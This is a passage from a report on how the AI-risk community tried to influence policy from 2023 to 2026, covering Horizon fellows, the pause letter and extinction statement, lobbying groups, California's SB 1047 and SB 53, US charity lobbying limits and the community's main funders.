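Bordelon reported that fellows on Capitol Hill "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". One piece of evidence was Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship, which listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's possible activities. That description was written for applicants and does not show that any fellow drafted a particular bill. Photographs also showed two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September, which proves that they had access but not that they influenced anything.

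Politico asked the offices what their fellows did:

| Office | Fellow's subject | Reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | Senior aides always supervised the fellow; the senator decided policy |
| Rounds (Republican) | AI | None |
| Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow had limited involvement in AI policy |
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan |
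| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow worked under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee had since hired the fellow full time |

Offices have an obvious interest in saying that their elected members make the decisions, but neither the replies nor Politico's reporting identifies a provision that a Horizon fellow wrote or changed. Heinrich had also taken a fellow from the first cohort, before ChatGPT made AI a prominent subject in the Senate. That placement looks more like an early investment in someone who might become useful than an attempt to join a negotiation already under way.

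Politico's clearest example of an attempt to influence legislation came from RAND. In April 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for AI licensing to members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups established by eBay's founder. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND's spokesperson confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted confidentiality because the proposal was unfinished. It was not an official RAND report. Politico did not show that the proposal led to Blumenthal's plan. But Alstott was asking Congress for a specific kind of law, and the article does not show any Horizon fellow doing so.

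Fellows could still have influence that is hard to document. A fellow who prepares a senator for a hearing may affect which questions the senator asks and which experts the office calls afterwards, even without promoting a funder's proposal. The funder's influence comes mainly from deciding what kinds of expertise to pay for, and it could be considerable in an office where nobody else knows much about AI.

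### Export controls and the later dispute

Work on export controls is better evidence that fellows dealt with policies the community cared about. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's profiles describe one fellow as "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another fellow researched export controls at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to continue working in government.

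The Examiner also pointed to Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had a Horizon fellow in his office. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act, so the fellow's influence on it remains an inference. Many Republicans supported export controls on national security grounds, and Banks could easily have introduced the same bill without a fellow.

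By then, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It told the Examiner that its fellows and donors came from across the political spectrum and that hosts decided what fellows worked on. An unnamed source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and export controls. Others had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI or against burdensome regulation.

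The range of donors is harder to check. Grantable lists about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave about 39% of this, and 58% came through three providers of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors recommend gifts. For gifts made through these funds, the records list the provider but not the donor. Horizon may have many independent donors, or some of this money may come from people close to its original funder.

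In November 2025 the dispute widened to the whole community. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires.

### Horizon in 2026

The attacks did not shut Horizon's network out of the Trump administration. People who attended its 2025 workshop on AI policy now work at or with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Others have gone to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and the House committee on competition with China. A weekend workshop provides much less training than a fellowship, and some attendees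 may already have been heading for such jobs.

In 2023 Zwetsloot hoped that the government would eventually employ enough experts to make programmes like his unnecessary, but Horizon has since expanded. Its call for the 2027 cohort, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. The base salary for an ordinary fellow has risen to $130,000. Applicants now also go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test.

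Horizon is also recruiting more experienced people. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship places professionals with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. The main fellowship has a new senior level, which pays at least $190,000 and is for people who typically have 12 or more years of full-time experience. Horizon expects them to lead parts of a host's work and advise senior decision-makers. The host will still direct their work. Heinrich said in 2023 that senior aides supervised his fellow, but such supervision would be less reassuring if the fellow were the senior adviser.

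## New lobbying groups and public campaigns

Horizon said it had no policy goals, and GovAI and Epoch chose not to campaign. In 2023, other groups took up this work. Some asked legislators for particular laws, while others tried to win public support first.

### What a charity may spend on lobbying

Most of the community's American organizations were charities or projects of charities. A 501(c)(3) charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying makes up a "substantial part" of its activities, according to the IRS. Because that phrase is vague, a charity can instead choose the test in section 501(h) of the tax code, which sets a dollar limit based on how much the charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year.

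The table applies the rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* to a charity that spends $4 million, about what GovAI spent in 2023.

| Part of the charity's spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $2.5 million | 5% | $125,000 |
| **Total: $4 million** | | **$350,000** |

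The limit stops rising at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, so the one in this example would owe $25,000 if it spent $450,000 on lobbying. A charity that lobbies excessively over a four-year period may lose its tax exemption. Spending on appeals to the public is capped at 25% of the overall limit, or $87,500 in this example, according to a guide from Political Law Briefing (2026).

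The limit applies to the legal organization, so projects with the same fiscal sponsor share a single limit. A sponsor with ten projects and a budget of $20 million could spend only $1 million on lobbying for all of them.

The definition of lobbying is narrower than many people would expect. Under the federal regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, direct lobbying means contacting legislators, their staff or certain other officials about specific legislation and expressing a view on it. Grassroots lobbying is aimed at the public. It must also encourage people to act, for instance by giving them a legislator's phone number. Several common kinds of policy work don't count:

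- **Nonpartisan analysis:** A study may support a pending bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. In one of the regulation's examples, a study of a pesticide backs a Senate ban and names undecided senators, and this is not lobbying. It becomes lobbying if the study tells readers to write to those senators.
- **Comments on agency rules:** Legislation does not include decisions by executive agencies. A charity can even send an agency a detailed draft of the rules it wants.
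- **Requested advice:** A charity can give technical advice to a legislative committee that has asked for it in writing. If it submits testimony against a bill on its own initiative, that is lobbying.
- **Discussion of broad problems:** A charity can tell a legislator about a problem without limit if it takes no position on a specific bill or proposal.

GovAI's and IAPS's responses to government requests for comment were therefore not lobbying for tax purposes. RAND's help with President Biden's executive order was not lobbying either, because an executive order is not legislation. The AI licensing proposal that RAND's Jeff Alstott sent to congressional staff came much closer to qualifying.

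One rule gives charities a reason to leave lobbying to unrelated groups. If a charity publishes a report that takes a side on a bill and then mails it out with an appeal to contact legislators, the money it spent preparing the report in the six months before the mailing can count as grassroots lobbying. If an unrelated organization sends out the appeal instead, that spending counts only if there is clear and convincing evidence that the report's main purpose was lobbying, including evidence that the two organizations cooperated.

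According to the IRS, a 501(c)(4) can make lobbying its main activity, so it avoids most of these calculations. But a charity that loses its status for lobbying too much can't become a 501(c)(4), so a charity that expects to lobby a lot needs to set up a second organization in advance.

These rules explain the form the new lobbying groups took. They explain much less well why there was so little lobbying before 2023, since a charity of GovAI's size could have paid for one or two experienced lobbyists without exceeding the limit.

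### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable. If the labs did not quickly agree to it, the letter urged governments to impose a moratorium.

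The companies were supposed to use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts, and outsiders would audit the rules. The letter also listed longer-term requests to policymakers, including new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large stocks of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. Other signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. The FAQs also say that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors signed within nine days. The best-known signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to MIT Technology Review's *What's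 changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023). The institute eventually counted more than 33,000 signatures.

Researchers who had mostly written papers and advised officials also campaigned publicly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER explained on BBC radio why he had signed the open letter, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

The launch was careless. Someone shared the text on social media before the institute was ready, and people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed, so the institute had to improve its checks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, was the letter's first reference. Its authors publicly objected that the letter drew attention to hypothetical future minds and away from what companies were already doing. The institute replied to this kind of criticism that it was concerned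 about present harms too.

The main request was also hard to apply because there was no agreed way to tell whether an unfinished system would be more powerful than GPT-4. The institute sensibly suggested using the amount of computation in a training run, but this left the threshold undecided.

The letter probably wasn't lobbying under the tax rules, because it did not refer to a bill or ask readers to contact their legislators. A charity could therefore publish it without using any of its lobbying allowance. On 12 April the Future of Life Institute published more specific recommendations for governments in *Policymaking In The Pause*, including mandatory outside audits, national AI agencies and regulation of access to computing power.

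No company paused. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. He welcomed the growth in regulation since the letter but thought it was much too slow.

### From the letter to the Senate

Gary Marcus, a retired professor who had signed the pause letter, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, as PBS reported. The subcommittee also questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists Richard Blumenthal as chair. He later proposed licences for advanced AI.

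Marcus's presence did not make the senators more willing to support a pause. "There will be no pause," Cory Booker said, according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*. He pointed out that no enforcement body existed to impose one.

The companies also had better access to legislators than their critics did. Critics who testified had a few minutes each to speak in public. The night before his own testimony, Altman answered questions from dozens of members of Congress over dinner, and several told reporters they were impressed.

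The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke at a closed Senate forum on AI on 24 October 2023. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) describes the institute to senators as an independent non-profit. According to the institute, he recommended a federal AI agency, mandatory cybersecurity standards and liability for developers of advanced general-purpose systems. He was also one of about a hundred people at the Bletchley Park summit a week later.

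Before that summit, the Future of Life Institute had sent the British government a draft declaration and a plan for what should follow. It had also pressed the government to invite China, which it did. In its recommendations, the institute reminded Sunak that tens of thousands of people had signed its letter calling for a pause, so it clearly regarded the letter as a reason for officials to listen.

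It is hard to know how many of these invitations resulted from the letter, because legislators had become interested in AI after ChatGPT and Tegmark was already a well-known author. But the invitations are good evidence that asking for a pause did not make the institute unwelcome.

### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity that does technical research, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not include a policy proposal or a call to halt any activity.

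Because the statement made no demand, people who had refused to pause could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many other academics. No leaders from Meta signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the embarrassing false signatures that had appeared on the pause letter.

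In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on LessWrong, the center said it hoped to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of views the public treats as acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute supported the statement and published its own demands the same day in *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023). It called for an approval system like the one for new medicines, in which the developer of a very capable model would have to show that its benefits outweighed its risks before releasing it. Companies would also need an audit of their safety plans before a large training run. The institute wanted international agreements modelled on nuclear treaties and a ban on openly publishing the most powerful systems unless they met strict requirements, and it repeated its call for a pause.

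The company heads had not agreed to any of this. Altman could sign the center's statement and still build larger models, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion was reasonable, because describing a product as a possible threat to civilization makes it sound powerful to investors. But it does not explain well why academics signed, since many of them had no product to sell.

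The statement was probably more useful to lobbyists than the letter, because a legislator who worried about looking ridiculous could now point out that people building the technology had signed it. The Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had referred to extinction risk in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. But the statement did not help legislators choose among licensing, audits and a pause, so the lobbying groups had to argue about those policies without the companies' signatures to cite.

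### The Future of Life Institute's policy staff

The Future of Life Institute was already doing what amounted to lobbying before either statement appeared. It says its AI policy work began in 2017. Its *2022 Annual Report* lists 19 staff, of whom six had policy jobs and a seventh managed its work on autonomous weapons. It spent $4.4 million that year, including about $440,000 (10%) on staff time for European advocacy and $220,000 (5%) on staff time for US advocacy.

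Under the 501(h) formula, a charity with that budget could have spent up to about $370,000 on lobbying. The institute spent more than that on advocacy, but advocacy includes many activities that the tax rules don't count as lobbying, so the figures are not evidence that it exceeded the limit.

The institute's main target in Europe was the EU's AI Act. In August 2021 it told the European Commission that the law should cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for many tasks. Slovenia, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, proposed excluding these systems. The institute kept briefing policymakers, and in May 2022 the French presidency added requirements for developers of general-purpose AI. The institute claims an "instrumental role" in this but does not show what France would have done otherwise. It was, however, asking for the change well before ChatGPT made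 general-purpose AI an obvious subject for a law.

In Washington, the institute contributed to a bill on preparing the government for global catastrophes and to a NIST risk management framework. Its American work was the smaller part of what it did until the letter brought that work a much larger audience. The institute says it now has more than 35 full-time staff.

The institute had more freedom than most charities to take unpopular positions. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave it a large, unconditional donation in 2021. In 2022 it relied almost entirely on that money, with about $10,000 in income from other sources.

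### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Safety described its mission in May 2023 as research, field-building and advocacy. It did most of its lobbying through a separate 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which registered to lobby Congress. The fund's requests to Congress were fairly modest. For example, it asked for money for the government's new AI Safety Institute, a request legislators could support without deciding whether AI might cause extinction. The fund was more ambitious in California, where it helped sponsor a bill.

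This arrangement kept the charity within its limits, but the two organizations had almost the same name. Few readers of the center's research papers would notice the legal difference between the center and the fund.

Thomas Larsen, who had worked on technical AI safety, announced the Center for AI Policy in August 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, later became its executive director. The center was a small 501(c)(4) in Washington with no research charity backing it, and its staff met with congressional offices to ask for strong safety laws.

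In April 2024 the center published a complete model bill. It would have required developers of the most dangerous systems to get a permit from a new federal agency, which would also have had emergency powers to stop AI activity that threatened the public. The chief advantage of a complete draft was that congressional offices could take clauses from it directly. But few members of Congress were prepared to introduce anything so strict, and none introduced the bill as a whole. GovAI's Policy Team had expected other groups to take its recommendations to politicians, and the center was the kind of organization that could have done so.

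Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, has lobbied publicly in Washington mainly since 2024, after the period this report covers. By then, the community was copying a model the two earlier groups had already tried.

### Encode Justice

Encode Justice was older than the other lobbying groups. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerized risk assessments. Its members were mostly students, and its early campaigns were about biased algorithms and surveillance rather than catastrophic risk.

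In 2023 Encode Justice began to work with the Future of Life Institute. On 25 October, the day after Tegmark spoke at the Senate forum, the two groups published a letter calling for three US policies, including a licensing system, to deal with both present harms and future threats. The letter was a partial answer to critics of the pause letter, who said that concern about extinction was crowding out everything else.

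The partnership gave the institute an ally that was clearly not a group of wealthy technologists, and the institute helped Encode Justice place articles and arrange interviews. Revanur also appeared on the institute's podcast.

In 2024 they worked together again on the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, where they campaigned to make everyone involved in producing a harmful fake legally liable, including the software's developer. The National Organization for Women also joined, to fight fake sexual images. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the coalition later supported SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. Coalitions in other fields often broaden in this way, though some members may have cared much less about catastrophic risk than about deepfakes.

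### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI tried to build a protest movement. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in spring 2023. Its members held their first protest that May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and later protested at the Bletchley Park summit. They wanted an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers could build them safely and under democratic control.

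A protest group like PauseAI can work with volunteers and very little money. It doesn't need officials to like it, so it can ask for exactly what its members believe in. But PauseAI's protests in 2023 were small, and a legislator could reasonably conclude that few voters would reward a vote for a pause. AIPI's polls showed much broader agreement, but PauseAI would have needed to get the people who agreed to protest, write to their legislators or vote on the issue.

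ControlAI, a British campaign group that also began in 2023, combined advertising with detailed policy proposals. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, also worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, argued that voluntary commitments by companies were no answer to the risk of extinction. He proposed three measures:

- a multinational consortium to put the development of advanced AI under democratic oversight
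- a global cap on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system
- safety evaluations that developers would have to pass before critical experiments

This put ControlAI in disagreement with ARC Evals, which was promoting voluntary scaling policies in the same months. Miotti thought these policies would delay necessary laws.

ControlAI has since moved closer to ordinary lobbying. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Politicians' signatures are much easier to get than a new law, but they give the group a list of supporters to approach when a bill appears.

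### SB 1047 in California

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was the first serious test of the new lobbying groups. In California, an outside organization can sponsor a bill by proposing it to a legislator and working for its passage. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, a group concerned with economic power.

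The bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and cost over $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and pay for regular independent audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Several of these ideas, including compute thresholds and outside audits, came from the community's research.

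The Future of Life Institute focused its US work that year on supporting the bill. Labour unions and well-known actors also supported it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener accepted many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

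Both houses passed the bill by large majorities in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. The first objection is strongest against thresholds based on compute. It is a weaker argument for having no rule at all, because the largest models are also the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before.

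The lobbying groups had therefore persuaded the legislature to pass the bill, but not the one man who could veto it. A sponsor needs votes from many legislators, but most of them face little pressure on a technical subject, whereas companies and donors can focus on the single politician who decides on a veto. The fund and its allies were new to lobbying and had far less money than their opponents.

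The institute predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before something similar succeeded, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) was again a sponsor. The sponsors had learned from the veto how much they would have to give up. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require audits and is much weaker on liability than the vetoed bill.

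### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy fared worse. In May 2025 Green-Lowe appealed for donations on LessWrong, writing that the center had been unable to get money from the field's traditional donors and would have to shut down within about 30 days without new funding. The appeal did not raise enough to keep the center going as it was.

The Center for AI Policy had trouble raising money partly because it was a 501(c)(4). Donors can't deduct gifts to such groups from their taxes, and some charitable foundations find it difficult to give to them, so the center had fewer possible donors than a research group of the same size. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was affiliated with a well-known charity, and the Future of Life Institute had Buterin's donation, but the Center for AI Policy had to persuade a small number of funders every year.

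In the posts that followed his appeal, Green-Lowe argued that funders paid for far too much research and far too little advocacy, and that good proposals were going nowhere because nobody was presenting them to Congress. He knew the work well, but he was also raising money for it. Funders may have thought that his center was asking for too much or achieving too little. Congress had passed none of the major laws the center wanted, but a better-funded group would have faced the same Congress and a new administration hostile to regulation.

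The closure of one small organization is therefore weak evidence about lobbying in general, though it is better evidence that an independent 501(c)(4) was a fragile way to lobby. Relationships with congressional staff take years to build, and they are of little use to anyone else once the lobbyists have left.

### Whether lobbying damaged the researchers

Supporters of open lobbying thought that companies would not restrain themselves. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre wrote that AI companies admitted the danger but kept speeding up and lobbied aggressively against regulation, so safety "will have to be imposed from the outside". On this view, researchers who only published their proposals would lose out to chief executives who met senators in person. Green-Lowe added that officials can't adopt a recommendation if nobody explains it to them and asks them to act.

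Lobbying can also be defended on grounds of honesty. Registered lobbyists have to disclose some of what they do, and legislators know what the lobbyists want. Politico's articles on Horizon and RAND made such an impression largely because the people involved said they were not pursuing particular laws, or had asked others to keep their proposals private.

One argument against lobbying is that it could weaken trust in research groups. Epoch depends on its reputation for neutrality, and METR needs companies to give it access. If officials and companies come to see everyone who worries about catastrophic risk as part of one campaign, they may start to discount both groups' measurements. Another argument is Muehlhauser's earlier worry about sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action will help or harm. A lobbyist who succeeds with the wrong law does more harm than a researcher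 who publishes a wrong idea.

The groups gave their critics some grounds for attack. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety services. Opponents of SB 1047 said he could profit from a law that required safety audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024, which was the right response, but the accusation was already part of the debate on the bill.

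Money also passed between groups that were supposed to have different roles. In 2023, the year it called for a pause, the Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $1.4 million for ARC Evals, which said it favoured neither faster nor slower AI progress. It also recommended $769,000 for CLTR, which advised the British government, and $500,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community". A sceptical official who saw these grants would have some reason to doubt that the researchers and the campaigners were separate, although the grants don't show that the institute influenced a test result or a briefing.

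So far there is more evidence of suspicion than of lost access. Companies kept giving METR their unreleased models after the letter, and governments kept consulting GovAI, Epoch and RAND. The worst disputes over RAND and Horizon concerned private advice and placements, which critics could present as hidden influence. The community would probably have faced many of the same attacks even if nobody had registered to lobby.

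## Who paid, and what the money allowed

Four sources supplied most of the community's money between 2021 and 2023: Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and, for less than a year, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The law and the donors' preferences made some kinds of work much easier to fund than others. Groups that did research or training could usually find a foundation to support them, while the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied, ran out of money.

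### The four main funders

| Funder | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | at least $58 million | at least $72 million | about $46 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | $22 million (all his grants) | about $7 million (AI safety grants through his fund) | about $30 million (AI safety grants through his fund) |
| Vitalik Buterin, to the Future of Life Institute | $665 million on paper | none known | none known |
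| FTX Future Fund | not yet founded | about $32 million | closed |

These figures are rough and cover technical AI safety research as well as policy. Most come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which adds up grants from public databases. Open Philanthropy's 2021 figure counts only its grants to CSET ($46.9 million) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI ($11 million), so the true total was higher. Its 2022 figure is the sum of the AI grants in a list of its awards. Open Philanthropy often pays several years of support in one grant, so the drop in 2023 doesn't necessarily mean it was losing interest.

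Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2020 he pledged that each year for five years he would give away at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at that year's lowest price. For 2021 the minimum was $14.4 million (20,000 × $718.11), and he gave $22 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*.

Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. He expected it to bring in $10–25 million, but the institute raised about $500 million from it, according to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), a news story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. If that is right, this one gift was worth more than everything Open Philanthropy had given for AI risk by May 2025, which Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* puts at just over $450 million.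 The institute has spent the money slowly. Its *Finances* reports spending of $17 million in 2024, about half of it on grants to other organizations.

Three of the four funders therefore depended at least partly on the price of cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy, whose money came from Facebook shares, was by far the steadiest funder, so it was the natural choice for a group that needed to pay salaries for several years.

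### Open Philanthropy's share of five organizations' income

The table shows Open Philanthropy's known grants to each organization as a share of that organization's total known donations. For Horizon, it counts money from Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advises.

| Organization and period | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, to October 2026 | $47.8m ÷ $50m | 96% |
| Apollo Research, 2023 | $1.54m ÷ ($1.54m + $0.88m from Tallinn's fund) | 64% |
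| Alignment Research Center (ARC), 2022 | $1.52m ÷ ($1.52m + $2.18m from Tallinn's fund) | 41% |
| Horizon, 2022–2024 | $11.8m ÷ $30.1m | 39% |
| Future of Life Institute, to 2022 | $1.9m ÷ ($1.9m + $0.5m from Tallinn's fund + $10m from Elon Musk + about $500m from Buterin) | 0.4% |

The shares cover different periods and leave out client fees and any donors missing from the public record. These omissions probably make the Apollo and ARC shares too high, since each compares only two funders. ARC's row also excludes an FTX grant that ARC later returned, and including it lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 31%. Horizon's 39% is a minimum, because many of its donors are anonymous. Open Philanthropy may also have directed money not counted here, since Berger says its database generally leaves out grants it advised other donors to make.

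Even so, organizations differed widely in how much they relied on Open Philanthropy. Epoch, which collects data and takes no position on policy, relied on it for almost all of its funding, while the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause, used hardly any Open Philanthropy money.

The funders also overlapped. Open Philanthropy provided about half the money of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. Tallinn has sat on the Future of Life Institute's board since the institute was founded. A new group could apply to four or five funders and still depend on two or three people for the money.

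### What a foundation may pay for

Good Ventures is a private foundation, which in US law usually means a charity funded by one family or company. Private foundations face stricter lobbying rules than the charities they support. A foundation that lobbies, or earmarks a grant for lobbying, owes a 20% tax on the amount, and more if it doesn't correct the mistake.

A foundation can still support a charity that lobbies. It can give general support, which the charity may spend as it likes within its own lobbying limit. Or it can fund a particular project, as long as the grant doesn't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If a project costs $1 million and includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $900,000, and someone else has to supply the rest.

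Grants to a 501(c)(4) are harder because the foundation has to restrict the money to charitable purposes, keep it out of lobbying and obtain reports on how the group spends it. There is little point in funding a lobbying group on those terms. Research, fellowships and data collection raise none of these problems, so a grantmaker could fund Rethink Priorities' AI governance research or RAND's training programme without much legal work.

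But the law only partly explains the preference for research. Open Philanthropy could have given general support to more charities that lobbied within their legal limits, and its donors could have written personal cheques to a 501(c)(4). Muehlhauser's doubts about whether regulation would help or harm probably mattered at least as much. By late 2025, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, were less cautious. Forbes India's *Change agents* describes their AI giving as an attempt to influence companies through research, policy advocacy "and even lobbying".

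Open Philanthropy was willing to support a charity that also did advocacy, the Center for AI Safety. It gave the center $5.2 million in November 2022 and another $4 million in April 2023, the month before the center's statement on extinction. In October 2023 it made an "exit grant" to cover about one more year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. The timing alone is weak evidence that the center's advocacy had put the funder off, since funders also leave when a grantee can raise money elsewhere.

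Individual donors filled the funding gap unevenly. The Future of Life Institute, which says its donor Vitalik Buterin has no part in its decisions, raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024. It paid for nearly everything else from its endowment, which let it keep campaigning within the lobbying limit for charities.

The Washington 501(c)(4)s had no such endowment. They don't have to name their donors publicly, so it is hard to say who funded the Center for AI Policy or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

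### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. In its first six months or so, it gave about $32 million for AI safety, slightly more than Tallinn's fund gave in all of 2023. It also favoured newcomers to the field. Its grants included $490,000 for a programme to teach students about machine learning safety and $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers' forecasts.

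The loss of expected funding was larger than the loss of funding already received. The collapse may have cut longtermist funding by hundreds of millions of dollars a year compared with what organizations had planned for. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short by roughly $450,000 a month.

Grantees also risked having to repay their grants, even if they had already spent the money on salaries. An American bankruptcy court can order the return of payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed, if the company received nothing of similar value in exchange. Gifts fit that description almost by definition, and every Future Fund grant fell within the two years. Payments made in the last 90 days were especially at risk.

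ARC was in an easier position. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that its $1.25 million grant belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside until it knew how to return it. According to a 2024 update, ARC has since paid the money to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC acknowledged that the decision was simple because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters. One of them, Open Philanthropy, gave ARC exactly $1.25 million in November 2022, which may well have been a replacement for the FTX grant.

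Universities had the same problem. Stanford decided to return gifts that FTX's new managers put at about $5.5 million in a lawsuit, according to Fortune (2023). Most of that money was for pandemic research.

Effective Ventures was more exposed than either. GovAI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and several other projects were all legally part of it, and some of them had taken FTX money. A claim over one project's grant therefore threatened the others, and so did an inquiry by Britain's charity regulator. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also said it would break itself up, so its projects had to set up their own charities or find another host. GovAI separated in 2024 as part of this process.

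FTX's collapse also left the community more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which gave Effective Ventures $11.4 million in general support in December 2022. But Open Philanthropy didn't simply replace the lost money. In 2023 its AI safety teams were short of staff rather than funds. Berger later wrote that Open Philanthropy had increased its spending on technical AI safety too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior people and partly because its earlier grants had been disappointing.

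### Whether concentrated money narrowed the field

Academic criticism of the funding is more careful than the talk of "capture" in the press. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares standards for what counts as knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their view, its recruitment and research reinforce each other. Someone might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from a related charity, win a prize, and then do research that newcomers read on the forum.

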